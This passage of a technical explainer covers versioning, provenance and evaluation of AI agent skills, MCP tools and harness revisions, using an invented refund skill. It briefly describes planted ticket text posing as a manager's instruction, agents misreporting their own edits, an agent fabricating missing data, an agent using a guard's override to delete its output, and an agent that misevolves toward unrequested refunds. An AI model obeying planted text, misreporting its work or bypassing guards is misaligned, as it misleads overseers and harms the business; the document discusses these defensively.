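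Some systems require a higher version number even when a developer is restoring old content. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a public registry where developers publish MCP servers, and they can't change or reuse a version string once it's published. If the strings follow the usual three-number scheme, the registry marks the highest as the latest. A developer who wants to undo 1.4.0 can't publish 1.3.0 again, and publishing the old content as 1.3.1 would leave 1.4.0 marked as the latest. The developer has to publish it as 1.4.1 or higher, so anyone who looks only at the numbers will mistake the rollback for an upgrade.

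Google Cloud's *Manage skill revisions* describes how a user can make an older, unchangeable revision the default again without creating a new one. The audit trail therefore has to record when the default changed, or nobody could reconstruct which revision was active on a given day.

### When the folder stays the same

If someone edits a script but not SKILL.md, the folder hash changes, and a reviewer can tell from the individual file hashes that only the script is different. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a research system that more formally separates each skill's stated intent from an executable rubric that checks the agent's progress. The system can revise the rubric without changing the intent, and it records separate version numbers for the skill and the rubric.

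A folder hash doesn't change when software outside the folder changes. Scripts often rely on packages that other people maintain. If a currency script installs the latest version of a conversion package, it may behave differently next week even though no file in the skill has changed. Under the Agent Skills specification, scripts should be self-contained or document their dependencies, but a documented requirement can still be open-ended. One of the specification's examples is "Requires Python 3.14+ and uv", which permits every later version of Python.

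Pinning means accepting only one exact version, usually identified by its hash, until someone approves another. For packages, the author can add a lock file to the skill folder that lists each package with its exact version and hash. The folder hash then covers the lock file, so a package update changes the hash and shows up as a revision. The hash may still not cover the packages themselves. Skills CLI, for example, skips the node_modules folder, where JavaScript packages are normally installed, so its hash wouldn't change if someone altered an installed package by hand.

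A skill can be an unpinned dependency too. If a user names a skill without a version, GitHub's *gh skill install* takes the latest release, or the current state of the main branch if there are no releases. Two colleagues who run the same command a day apart may get different versions of the skill. The command can also pin a skill to a release tag or a commit, and pinned skills are skipped during updates. A tag can be moved to a different commit unless the repository's owner turns on immutable releases, so the commit is safer to record.

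The remaining case is a new model, which leaves the skill's files and hash the same but may follow the instructions differently. If the model were part of the skill's identity, every model update would create a new version of every skill, even though nobody had revised them. It is better to keep the skill's version unchanged and record the model and harness with each run and test result. Wang and colleagues found that commits that revise a skill also change harness configuration more often than comparable commits do, mainly standing instruction files and definitions of agents and commands. A skill hash alone would miss those changes, so the approved baseline has to cover the harness configuration and the model as well.

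### A research system that keeps its old versions

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, a research system for agents that revise their own skills. HASP keeps superseded versions available but doesn't let the agent use them. It pairs each skill's text with a small program that checks the agent's next step and, if necessary, changes the action or adds a warning to the context. At intervals during training, HASP examines the agent's remaining failures and proposes new or better skills, which must pass automatic checks and a review by a second model.

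An accepted skill goes into a folder whose name ends in a version number. If it improves on an existing skill, it gets the next number, and the old folder stays on disk so researchers can replay earlier runs. The agent loads only the highest-numbered version of each skill. A separate history file stores every decision with its review scores, so researchers can trace how the library developed without rerunning all the tasks.

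HASP keeps the files of old versions, which helps investigation because a run log that names an old version leads to its files. However, only the text of each version has its own folder. The programs for all generated skills go into a single shared file, so a hash of one version's folder would miss the code that intervenes. Because the highest-numbered version always loads, a rollback would require saving the old content under a new number. HASP can also retrain the model while the library changes, in which case an exact replay would need the old model as well as the old skill.

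### Tools that change under the same name

Tool versions are hard to record, partly because the Model Context Protocol specification has no version or hash field in a tool definition. The agent's call also doesn't identify the definition the model read beforehand.

An operator can put the fields of a received tool definition in a fixed order and then hash it. The definition should come from the list the agent received in that run, because a server may show different tools to users with different access rights, and a client may reuse a saved list for a period the server sets. The server's name isn't a reliable identifier because the specification doesn't guarantee that it is unique.

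The public MCP registry does not fill the gap, because its format has no place for tool definitions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a census of the whole registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, none of which contained a tool definition. The records do include server descriptions, the packages to install and the addresses of remote servers, so Kraishan compared those instead.

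Of the servers, 8,900 had more than one version, which gave 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions to compare. The description, packages or addresses changed at some point in 51.1% of these servers. In 40.6%, at least one change was what Kraishan calls silent, that is, the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. In 4.2%, or 370 servers, the remote address moved to a different host under the same registry name. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a user's review at installation could be out of date within a day.

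The figure for "silent" changes counts every rewritten description, and 36.4% of the servers had one, so it must include many corrections and clearer explanations. The registry gives each publication a new version string, so an operator could find these changes by comparing successive records, but the protocol doesn't notify a client that has already installed the server. Kraishan doesn't claim that the 370 moves were malicious and expects most to be routine. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a company that changes its hosting provider from an attacker who takes over its entry.

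The census covers one registry at one time, and other marketplaces may differ. It probably understates how much tools change, because a developer can rewrite a tool completely without changing its description, packages or address. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool declarations from source code, but only as they stood when he collected them, so they don't show how the tools changed over time. He recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host. Until then, clients can store the host and package hash at first use and warn the user if either changes.

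Some vendors have started to version their tools. GitLab plans to support the current and previous versions of each tool (*Establish a versioning system for MCP tools*). An operator who pins the older version would have until the next release to test the newer one.

### When an accepted call changes its meaning

The same tool call can have a different effect after a release. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates repositories, with an optional setting for making them private. Up to version 1.3, leaving the setting out produced a public repository. Project collaborator SamMorrowDrums changed the default to private in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* (2026), because agents could otherwise publish source code and its history by accident. Version 1.4 includes the change.

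The new default is safer, but it creates a risk for an agent that has read the new definition. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examines the case where the model forms its call under version 1.4 and version 1.3 carries it out. This can occur when an operator rolls the server back while the call waits for a person's approval, or when old and new copies of the server run side by side during an update. To create a private repository, the model correctly leaves out the setting, but the older server then requests a public one. The call is valid under both versions, so it produces no error. Kim and Kang confirmed this using the real releases, with a local recorder in place of GitHub so that the tests exposed no code.

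Microsoft's Azure server had a similar change in a default that controls access from the public internet. In both cases the tool definition also changed, so an operator who hashed the definitions would have noticed. But two releases of a reference server for Git had the same relevant definition, even though the older one treated a certain argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call. Two releases of DBHub, a database server, also had the same relevant definition, but the older one changed the database in read-only mode and the newer one refused. The hash of the definition would be the same before and after these two repairs, and only the version or hash of the program itself would differ.

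Kim and Kang also ran an end-to-end test with a commercial model and a synthetic tool. While a call waited for permission, they changed the tool's default and sent a notice that the list of tools had changed. The client kept the old arguments, and all 12 delayed calls had the new effect. A person who approved such a call would have approved a different effect from the one it had. Model Context Protocol now makes this kind of mismatch easy to produce because it allows any request to go to any running copy of a server.

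Pinning the call to the exact version would prevent the harm, but it can also block safe calls. In another test, Kim and Kang retired version 1.4 while calls were waiting and offered version 1.3 as the replacement. One kind of call explicitly asked for a private repository and the other relied on the default, and each was run three times. Exact pinning stopped all six calls, including the three safe ones that asked for a private repository. Accepting version 1.3 for everything completed all six, but the three that relied on the default became requests for public repositories. Kim and Kang's own method checks the effect of each call on the replacement server, and it completed the three safe calls and stopped the others. Someone must write and review a profile of how each tool behaves, so the method suits a few sensitive tools better than a large collection.

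Kim and Kang tested a handful of servers, choosing releases in which they knew the behavior had changed, so their study shows that the failure can happen with ordinary software but not how often it does. In their design, the harness keeps the definitions that the model saw and attaches their hash, along with the server program's identity, to the call, outside the text that the model reads. This added about 0.03 milliseconds per call on a single machine.

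### Which identifiers to record

Who holds the files determines what an operator can identify. A packaged tool is a program the operator installs and runs, while a remote tool runs on a vendor's machines.

| Item | Local skill | Packaged tool | Remote tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable label | Skill name and version number | Package name and exact version | Registry name, host, and any version the vendor states |
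| Content | Hash of the whole folder and of each file | Hash of the package and of the tool definitions | Hash of the tool definitions as received |
| Surroundings | Lock file for the scripts' packages | Lock file and settings | The operator's own settings and access rights |
| Parent | Record of each version it came from | Record of the version it replaced | Record of the last definitions received |
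| Changes it can miss | Anything a script downloads while running | Changes in outside services the tool uses | New code behind the same definitions |

The recorded parent of a remote tool's version may not be the version immediately before it, because the operator sees only some of the tool's versions. If the vendor makes three changes between two checks, the operator records only one. The record should therefore give the times of both checks, so that an investigator knows the period in which the changes took place.

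In the invented shop, an outside company runs the exchange-rate tool that version 8 calls. The shop can store the company's host and a hash of the tool's definition, and ask the company to include a build number in each response. The build number would be a declared field, since the shop can't check it against the program. The shop can also request the rate for the same past date every morning and compare the answer with the previous day's. A different answer would show that something had changed, even if the definition, host and build number stayed the same.

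## The source of feedback and the author of a revision

Hashes and parent pointers record which text replaced which, but not why anyone wanted the change or who allowed it. Many systems use a single author field for this, and the name in it can stand for as many as four people or programs.

### Four roles behind one name

Suppose the author field for version 8 of the invented refund skill contains the name of an employee, Dana. Dana may have gathered the customers' complaints, suggested a currency check, written the new instructions or approved them. A version record should name whoever filled each role:

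- The evidence supplier reported or produced the facts behind the revision. This may be a customer, an employee or a test program.
- The proposer decided that those facts called for a change to this skill.
- The writer produced the new text.
- The approver allowed the new version to go live.

When one person fills several roles, the record should repeat the name, because a blank could also mean that nobody filled the role. Naming who filled each role helps an investigator find the step that failed. If the complaints were accurate but the fault lay in the refund tool, the proposer chose the wrong thing to change. If the proposal was sound but the new sentence was ambiguous, the writer made the mistake and the approver missed it.

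Git stores an author and a committer for each commit. The committer is whoever applied the change. Neither has to be the approver, and Git has no field for evidence.

Some research systems use software to separate the source of feedback from the author of a revision. *SkillHone* (Li and Hu, 2026) describes a system in which some agents propose and write revisions while others run the skill on practice tasks and report problems. The testing agents can't edit the skill. The writing agents get reports without the expected answers or the test code, so they can't copy answers into the skill. For each step, the system records the diagnosis, the candidate revision, the evidence and the outcome, which may be acceptance, rejection, a request for changes or deferral.

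On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, skills from the full system scored 64.6%. The score fell to 58.2% when a single agent did both jobs, and to 51.2% when separate agents did them without a history of earlier decisions. The three versions ranked in the same order on a second benchmark. The version without a history also had only a score to work from, so the missing history may not explain the whole drop. Li and Hu measured the quality of the skills, but an investigator could use the same records to trace responsibility.

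### What maintainers record unprompted

Public repositories contain little of this information. In their October 2026 study, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,500 repositories of varying popularity from a snapshot of 138,133 SKILL.md files. They traced 7,959 files through Git, across renames and moves. Of these, 3,159 skills in 856 repositories had at least two versions, with 6,957 revision commits among them.

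The first and last texts differed for 2,608 skills. Software sorted the added and deleted lines by their form and found a changed rule or procedure in 55.0% of these skills. This category covers "must" or "never" constraints, conditional rules and numbered steps. Another 19% had changes to examples or code but not to rules, and 14% had changes only to other prose. The true share of rule changes may well be higher, because the software detected fewer than one in five of the constraints and conditional rules that a person had marked in a sample.

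To learn why maintainers made the changes, Wang and colleagues had three language models label every commit. The models' labels agreed only moderately with a person's, so the published shares come from 120 commits that the person labeled. Of these, 28% added content, 20% followed a change in code or tooling, and 18% corrected an error.

Only 0.4% of commit subjects (the first lines of commit messages) include a model version. Maintainers may revise a skill because of a new model without mentioning it, and a reader of the history can't tell how often this happens. Software can add this information to a version record with little effort by copying the model and harness versions from the run logs that prompted the revision.

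An AI agent or bot signature appears on 37.6% of revision commits, compared with 40.5% of other commits from the same repositories and period. These signatures include co-author lines, footers added by coding tools, and bot accounts. A person can paste in an agent's text without any of these, so the true share of agent-written revisions could be higher. A signature also doesn't show whether a person asked for the edit or read it before it went live. It is partial evidence about who wrote the revision, but it is not evidence about the other three roles.

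### Six kinds of evidence

The reason for a revision should refer to evidence a reader can inspect. The kind of evidence determines what the record needs to keep.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Failed run | What the agent did with a known version | Run log, skill hash, model and harness versions |
| Test verdict | Whether a particular check passed | Version of the test, number of runs and passes, raw output |
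| User complaint | That someone considered the result wrong | Ticket number and the matching run |
| Human instruction | What the organization wants | Original message, sender and the sender's authority |
| Agent's account | Where the agent reported difficulty | Full report, whether the agent knew the result, supporting log lines |
| Another project's history | That someone else adopted a change | Repository and exact commits |

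Failed runs are the source of feedback with the best experimental support. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested one revision procedure with feedback from failed runs, successful runs, or both. For each of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, they ran up to ten rounds of revision with each kind of feedback and kept the skill with the best validation score. In three combinations, no revision beat the original skill. In the other 11, the best skill came from mixed feedback nine times and from failures alone twice.

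Successful runs alone never produced the best result, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of mathematics problems, they raised the test score from 41.5% to 61.3%, while failures alone raised it to 56.6%. The record should therefore list the successful runs that the reviser saw as well as the failures. Good evidence doesn't guarantee a good edit, since only 55 of 388 candidate revisions across all the feedback types beat the previous best validation score.

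Many similar failures are weaker evidence for a revision than the same number of varied ones. Chen and colleagues grouped series of automatic revisions by how many kinds of failure the reviser had seen. The revisions introduced an average of 12.7 regressions when the reviser had seen one to three kinds, and 5.9 when it had seen nine or ten. The groups may have differed in other ways, but a record can easily include the number of distinct failures along with the total.

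*SKILLREVISE* (2026) distinguishes two ways test verdicts can mislead. A flaky test gives different verdicts on the same skill, perhaps because an outside service sometimes times out, and repeated runs will expose it. A partial test gives a consistent verdict but covers only some of the requirements, so repeating it doesn't help. If the invented shop's test checks only that the refund tool accepted the call, version 7 passes on every euro order.

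A customer can notice the wrong amount that such a test misses, but will rarely know whether the skill, the tool or the bank caused it. Satisfaction ratings are even harder to interpret. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a service agent that learns from past interactions to associate refunds with positive feedback and starts offering refunds nobody requested. The ratings would be genuine, but revising the agent to raise them would cost the shop money.

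An instruction from someone with authority can justify a revision even if the agent hasn't failed. If the shop's finance director decides that refunds must use the exchange rate from the day of purchase, that decision sets the policy, but it doesn't show that the agent is breaking it. The record should keep the original message, because a paraphrase can easily make the instruction broader. When a revision follows a change in code or tooling, as a fifth of the hand-labeled commits did, the record should also point to that change.

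Another project's history shows only that its team adopted a change for its own reasons. When Chen and colleagues fed raw changes from public skills into an automatic revision loop, average scores for all four models were lower than with the same loop without those changes. Scores rose when a model first condensed the changes into general lessons. Each lesson should link to the commits behind it, so that a reviewer can judge whether it fits the skill being revised.

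### Recording what failed and what worked

*SKILLREVISE* describes a system that repairs a skill using the results of test runs. Before the model writes the new version, it must fill in a revision trace. It first lists the requirements it can observe and marks the others as unknown. A failure ledger then lists the failed checks with their likely causes, and a preserve ledger lists the checks that passed and the choices that probably made them pass. The model also gets up to four repair principles from a small library and must explain why it used or ignored each one.

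In one test task, an agent had to speed up a shopping website. With the first skill, the checkout took 916 milliseconds against a limit of 800, while checks on the interface and the shopping cart passed. The checkout time went into the failure ledger and the passing checks into the preserve ledger. The revised skill included instructions to measure the slow part first and to leave the tested behavior alone, and the agent then passed every check.

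If the evidence doesn't point to a defect in the skill, SkillRevise records an abstention and stops. Operators could benefit from doing the same, because a later reader could then tell a complaint that someone examined and rejected from one that nobody read.

In *SKILLREVISE*, the full system solved 53 of 86 tasks, and 42 without the preserve ledger. When the model revised freely, with no trace to fill in, it solved 52, perhaps because the free-form prompt also told it not to break checks that already passed. The main benefit of the trace, as the paper concludes, is that people can inspect it.

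Even that benefit depends on how well the model fills in the form. Of 122 revisions, 26 had no structured failure ledger. The broad diagnostic labels also barely distinguished cases, since one of them, "context pollution", appeared in 207 of 208 entries. A failed check with its measured value, such as the checkout time, is more informative than a category chosen from a list.

### Tracing each edit to its source

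A single revision often combines edits from different sources. VCE-Skill, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses both lessons from public histories and proposals based on the agent's own runs. Each lesson gets a tag such as EXP-1, and each proposal gets a tag such as SELF-1. When the system merges them into a list of candidate edits, each edit keeps the tags of every lesson and proposal that contributed to it.

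A tag is a declared field, and the writer might not make the edit as proposed, so VCE-Skill compares the tagged proposals with the difference between the old and new skill. An edit that appears in the new text counts as +1 if it came from public histories and −1 if it came from the agent's runs. It counts as 0 if it is missing, only partly done or from mixed sources. The average is positive if public histories contributed more and negative if the agent's runs did. For example, if a revision has four proposed edits, and the new text includes two from public histories, one from the runs and not the fourth, the average is (1 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.25.

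If the validation score improves, the system relies slightly more on the source that contributed more. Otherwise, it relies slightly less on that source. This adjustment provides little evidence about which edit caused the improvement. In a published example, all four edits had mixed sources and all four appeared in the new skill. Of 507 validation cases, 17 went from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong. The source score was zero because the tags didn't distinguish the two sources' contributions.

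A language model does the matching, so the result is less certain than a hash or a diff. The comparison also runs only from the proposals to the new text, so it wouldn't flag an addition that nobody had proposed, which is the case a reviewer most needs to catch. An operator who adopts the method should also look for a source for each change in the diff.

### Using the agent's own account

An agent's run log may show that it called a tool five times without showing what it found confusing. *HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessCompass, a system that revises a coding agent's harness, including its prompts, tools and skills. After each failed task, the system requests two reports from the model that did the work, to learn what the log may not show.

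For the first report, the model is given the run log but not the verdict, and describes where the harness hindered it and what was missing. For the second, it is given the verdict and attributes the failure to the harness, its own reasoning, an ambiguous task or the environment. The model then reconciles the two reports, and another call checks the result against the log. The log must directly support any complaint about an existing tool. Direct support isn't possible for a request for a new tool, so the log must show a gap that the tool would plausibly have filled.

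A fixed procedure groups the surviving reports and calculates a confidence score from how much they agree, how many tasks they cover, and whether the reports from before and after the verdict match. Since a single model writes all the reports, they could agree and score highly just because the model tends to blame its tools. The score is better read as a measure of consistency than as the probability that the complaint is correct.

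Each edit gets an entry in a change manifest. Two optional fields, "agent_feedback_evidence" and "feedback_confidence", hold the identifiers of the relevant reports and their score. Under the instructions, these fields can only supplement evidence from the runs. The published template has no separate field for that run evidence, so anyone copying the format would need to add one to record it.

The results support this caution. Adding the reports raised the score on the 50 tasks used for revision from 62% to 66%, a difference of two tasks, but lowered it on 450 other tasks from 58.4% to 55.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that edits based on the reports may have fitted the first 50 tasks too closely. The score on the other tasks rose to 60.4% after they added a step that merges separately developed edits and discards doubtful ones.

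### Invented reasons and planted feedback

The reason given in a version record may be a rationalization. A maintainer who preferred different wording can search the tickets afterward for a complaint that fits, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any edit. SkillRevise makes the model write its trace before the new skill, but both come from a single response, so the order is weak evidence of what led to the edit. HarnessCompass has the model write its first report without seeing the verdict, because a model told that it failed may invent a difficulty to explain the failure.

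A useful reason for a revision can be checked without knowing the writer's motive, which no record can establish. If the reason is "Version 7 sent dollar figures for euro payments in these twelve runs," a reviewer can look for the error in the runs, use timestamps to show that the runs came before the edit, and check that the new text addresses the error. A reviewer can't check a reason like "Improved clarity." The writer's summary of the edit also needs checking, because agents sometimes make false statements about their own changes.

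People can also give false feedback on purpose. Anyone who can complain to the invented shop can try to influence its refund skill. A fraudster might open thirty tickets claiming that refunds are too low, or write in a ticket that the manager has agreed to skip the return rules. An agent that reads tickets and revises skills could mistake the claim about the manager for an instruction.

Labeling evidence by its origin helps here. Text from a ticket remains a user complaint even if it is phrased as an order, and only messages from named employees count as human instructions. The shop should also match complaints to runs and count the affected orders rather than the tickets. If the thirty tickets match no incorrect refunds, they don't justify a revision. Matching won't stop someone who deliberately causes real failures, for example by placing strange orders until the agent makes a mistake,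 which is one reason to have an approver who did not supply the evidence or write the edit.

### The fields for the refund skill

Here is how the shop might fill in these fields for version 8. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence suppliers | Four customers, and the support employee who matched their tickets to runs |
| Proposer | Support team lead |
| Writer | Revising agent, with its model and harness versions |
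| Approver | Payments manager |
| User complaints | Four tickets; three match incorrect refunds, and the fourth customer had misread a bank statement |
| Failed runs | Three from the tickets and nine from a search of euro payments, all with folder hash 91ab |
| Successful runs | Twenty dollar refunds |
| Test verdicts | Version 7 passed every test, but the tests check only that the refund tool accepted the call |
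| Human instruction | None on which day's exchange rate to use |
| Agent's account | No difficulty reported before it learned the result; afterward it asked for an exchange-rate tool |
| Other projects' histories | None used |
| Behavior to preserve | Correct dollar refunds and the check against the return rules |

The twelve failed runs provide most of the evidence for the revision. They all show one kind of failure, so they support adding a currency check but not a broader rewrite of the skill. The agent's account adds little, because it asked for the tool only after someone had told it the refund was wrong. The record keeps the ticket from the customer who misread the statement, along with the result of the check, so that nobody later counts that ticket as a fourth failure.

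The tickets contain names and payment details. The record needs only the ticket numbers, as long as an investigator with the right access can still open the tickets.

The entry for human instruction explains why version 8 doesn't specify a day for the exchange rate. Nobody had decided on one, and the revising agent had no evidence to work it out from. An explicit "none" in that field would have given the payments manager a reason to ask before approving the text.

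## Expected benefit as a prediction that can be checked

The evidence for a revision comes from past runs, but its expected benefit concerns future runs, so it can be checked only after the edit. That check is possible only if the reviser wrote down what should change, and by how much, before seeing any results.

### From a rationale to a prediction

The rationale "improves reliability" gives a motive for the edit but is compatible with almost any result. If version 8 of the invented refund skill gets more euro refunds right but a few dollar refunds wrong, its writer can still claim that reliability improved.

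A prediction of benefit needs to be specific enough to be proved wrong, so it should state which cases it covers, what will be measured, how large a change is expected and when the result will be checked. The entries below are invented.

| Part | Too vague to check | Entry for version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Foreign-currency orders | 100 stored orders, with a list of ten that should start to pass and four that might stop passing |
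| Measure | Better handling | The customer receives the right amount in the right currency |
| Size | A clear improvement | From 80 passes to between 86 and 90 |
| Date | After release | Before approval, then on live refunds 30 days after release |

The range follows from the two lists. If all ten fixes work, 90 orders pass when none of the four risky orders breaks, and 86 pass when all four break.

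The entry should also specify the model, the harness and the number of runs per order, and the shop should run version 7 again under the same conditions. Otherwise a new model could raise the score even if the edit had no effect.

The reviser declares the prediction in a field of the record, and software can compute the outcome by comparing its lists with the test results. Software should also record when the reviser submitted the prediction, because a list written after the test could copy the results.

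### How Agentic Harness Engineering checks each edit

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes an automatic loop that attaches a prediction to every edit. One agent does coding tasks, and another, the evolve agent, revises the first one's harness. The evolve agent can change prompts, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, long-term memory, the settings of helper agents, and middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps. The coding agent starts with only a tool for running commands, so that little of its later success can come from earlier human tuning of the harness.

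Each round has five steps:

1. The coding agent attempts all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of work done through a command line. It attempts each task twice, and the benchmark's own tests decide which attempts succeed.
2. From the second round on, software compares these results with the predictions from the previous round. It gives each edit a verdict and reverts the edits it rejects.
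3. A debugging agent reads the run logs and writes a report on each task, with the causes of any failure.
4. The evolve agent reads the reports and verdicts and edits the harness, putting each change in its own Git commit.
5. The evolve agent writes a change manifest, which contains an entry for each edit. The next round tests those entries.

A manifest entry has an identifier, a description, the files changed, the failure pattern behind the edit, and the reason for changing that part of the harness. It also lists the tasks the edit is predicted to fix and the tasks it puts at risk. The benchmark's tests check these predictions in the next round. The template has no field for the size of the expected benefit. If an entry lists 14 predicted fixes, a reader can't tell whether five would count as a success, and the paper doesn't state how many must come true for an edit to be kept.

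The evolve agent can write only to the harness files, not to the tests, run logs or model settings, so it can't make a prediction come true by lowering the standard.

One early edit added eight general rules to the coding agent's prompt, including a rule to repeat the evaluator's check before finishing. The manifest listed 14 tasks that the edit was expected to fix. The edit also seems to have fixed an unlisted task, which required the agent to rebuild a damaged database. In one of its two earlier attempts, the agent had made up the missing rows and checked only that there were 11 of them. After the edit, both attempts passed, as they did in every later round. Checking only the 14 listed tasks would have missed this benefit.

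A failed prediction can also be useful. The coding agent sometimes finished a task correctly and then deleted the result while tidying up. The evolve agent added a written rule against this and a guard in the command tool that blocked such deletions. It predicted that these changes would fix several tasks, including one to set up a web server, but that task recovered only partly, and two rounds later both attempts at it failed. The coding agent had used the guard's override to delete the page it had just published. The evolve agent kept the guard but removed that use of the override, and both attempts then passed. An automatic rollback would have discarded the guard, even though the idea was mostly sound.

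The rule and the guard had the same four tasks on their lists of predicted fixes, and they went live together. Even if all four tasks had recovered, the results couldn't have shown which edit was responsible. To judge each edit separately, a reviser has to run each one alone, or at least give them different tasks.

The published pseudocode also shows how a result can be recorded against the wrong version. Each round tests the harness from the previous round, but the line that saves the best harness stores the one the evolve agent has just written, which hasn't run yet. This may be only a slip in the pseudocode. A version record can avoid the problem by storing each result with the hash of the files that produced it.

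### How often the predictions came true

Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened. Recall is the share of actual changes that the evolve agent had predicted. Lin and colleagues averaged both over nine rounds and compared them with random guesses.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
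| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

About a third of the fixes the evolve agent predicted happened, and it had predicted about half of the fixes that occurred. It did much worse on regressions. Over the nine rounds it predicted 43 regressions, of which five happened, and it missed another 40. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent can explain why an edit should help but can't reliably predict which tasks the edit will break.

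The comparison with chance makes the fix predictions look better than they are. The random guesses seem to come from all 89 tasks, since 45 regressions in nine rounds is five per round, or 5.6% of 89. But the evolve agent knew which tasks had failed, and a task that already passes every time can't be fixed. Random guesses limited to tasks with a failed attempt would have done better than 6.5%.

On the other hand, no reviser could have predicted every change. A task that the agent completes half the time will pass both attempts in a quarter of rounds and fail both in another quarter, even if nobody edits anything. With only two attempts per task, some of the "fixes" and "regressions" must be due to chance.

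Even modest precision is useful to a reviewer who knows what it is. If a third of the fixes a reviser predicted in the past happened, a new list of ten predicted fixes should bring three or four. The operator can calculate each reviser's precision from old version records, as long as nobody has deleted the failed predictions.

### Whether the harness became better

After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the best harness raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, a harness designed by people at OpenAI, scored 71.9%. With two attempts at each of 89 tasks, the gain was from 124 to 137 successes in 178 attempts.

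The loop used the same 89 tasks to find failures, choose the best harness and report the final score. Scores also fluctuated between rounds, at one point falling from 75.8% to 73.0% before reaching 77.0%. The highest of several such scores is usually partly due to luck. Lin and colleagues ran the main experiment only once, so it is unclear how much another run would gain.

The finished harness raised the success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that had played no part in the loop, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, the harness improved the results of three models from other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points. This is good evidence that the edits help more than one model, but these tests reused the 89 tasks on which the loop had developed the edits.

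The benefits of separate edits also can't simply be added together. Lin and colleagues tested parts of the finished harness separately in the original. The new memory alone gained 5.6 points, the new tools 3.3 and the new middleware 2.2, for a total of 11.1, while the new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. All the changes together gained only 7.3. Several parts made the agent check its work before finishing, so together they caused redundant checks. A team that adds up the expected benefits in its version records will probably overestimate the combined benefit.

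In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on a corrected version of the benchmark. They ran it for five rounds and switched off the component that collects ideas from outside sources. With GPT-5.4, the model Lin and colleagues had used, the score rose from 75.9% to 78.6% when the loop had access to the test results. When the loop used the agent's own judgment of its work instead, the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

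In a much simpler method with a similar budget, the unrevised agent tried each task five times and then chose its best attempt. This scored 79.2% without any test results. An operator considering a costly revision should therefore compare it with extra attempts by the parent version as well as with a single attempt.

Separate test tasks give a fairer picture of the gains. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the loop and its predictions to code repair in eight programming languages. For each language, the loop revised the harness on 20 tasks, and the researchers tested the revised harness on 50 others. The revised harness beat the minimal starting harness in most of the 24 combinations of language and model, but it gained almost nothing in Python with any model and little with GPT-5-mini in any language.

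Yang and colleagues attribute the missing gains to a shortage of mistakes that the harness could fix. A harness rule such as "check that the code compiles before submitting" helps only if the agent often submits code that doesn't compile. Such mistakes made up 70% of the defects their software detected in C++ and under 10% of those in Go. A reviser should count how often the target failure occurs before predicting how much an edit will help. Version 7 of the refund skill fails on 20 of the 100 stored orders, so an edit can fix at most 20 orders.

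Even a separate set of tasks is a less independent test if its results help decide which edits are kept. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every proposed edit comes with a record of the failure it targets, its expected effect and its risks. The reviser never sees the logs from the second of two task sets, but software accepts an edit only if neither set gets worse and at least one improves. The final score on the second set is therefore partly the result of selection. Because the rule depends only on total passes, an edit can be accepted even if its expected effect never appeared. An operator who wants an unbiased estimate needs a third set of tasks that nobody uses until the end.

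### Plausible edits that don't help

An edit can fail to help even when its diagnosis makes sense to a reviewer. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such edits are by giving six large models the logs of failed runs by a smaller agent. Each model wrote code to intervene in future runs, for example by adding a hint or blocking an action. The agent then repeated the same tasks with the code installed.

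The tasks involved online shopping, databases and household chores in a text-based simulation. The unmodified agent's average success rate was 44.3%. Edits from GLM-5.2, the best of the six models, raised it to 48.8%. Edits from Gemini-3.5-Flash left the average unchanged because gains in shopping and databases offset losses in household tasks.

Gemini produced 39 valid edits for the household tasks. Of these, 21 lowered the success rate, 12 raised it and six made no difference. The worst edit reduced one group of tasks from seven successes out of ten to none. Its code estimated which stage of a task the agent had reached and forced the next action. When a task involved two objects, the code made the agent put the first one down before collecting the second, overriding decisions the agent had previously got right.

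Shao and colleagues also tested whether an edit based on a few failures helps with other tasks. Each editor saw ten failures from each kind of task and wrote one edit per kind, which the researchers tried on the remaining 1,270 tasks. Averaged over three repetitions, Qwen3.5-397B's edits lowered success by 4.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lowered it by 0.4 points, but its results varied too much to distinguish this from no effect. A much smaller model, trained on the measured results of its own edits, raised success by 8.9 points.

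These edits were code, which usually has more power to override an agent than a sentence in a skill does. The large models also could not test their work before submitting it. Such trials can expose a bad prediction using little compute. *VERSE* (2026) describes an optimizer that can run the old and new harness on the same tasks, several times each. One of its checks flags any predicted fix that failed in the optimizer's own trials. A shop could do the same with three or four orders before paying to run all 100.

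### Which level of benefit the record predicts

An added rule can change what an agent writes without changing what it does, or change what it does without improving the result. In their study of 3,159 skills, Wang and colleagues measured changes in what the agent wrote, what it did, and the result. For rules that maintainers had added, such as an instruction to run a certain command, they compared the skill before and after the revision on requests that needed the rule.

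| Level | What counted as success | Average gain | Equivalent for the refund skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The answer contained the required command, path or name | 0.41 | The agent writes that the currencies must match |
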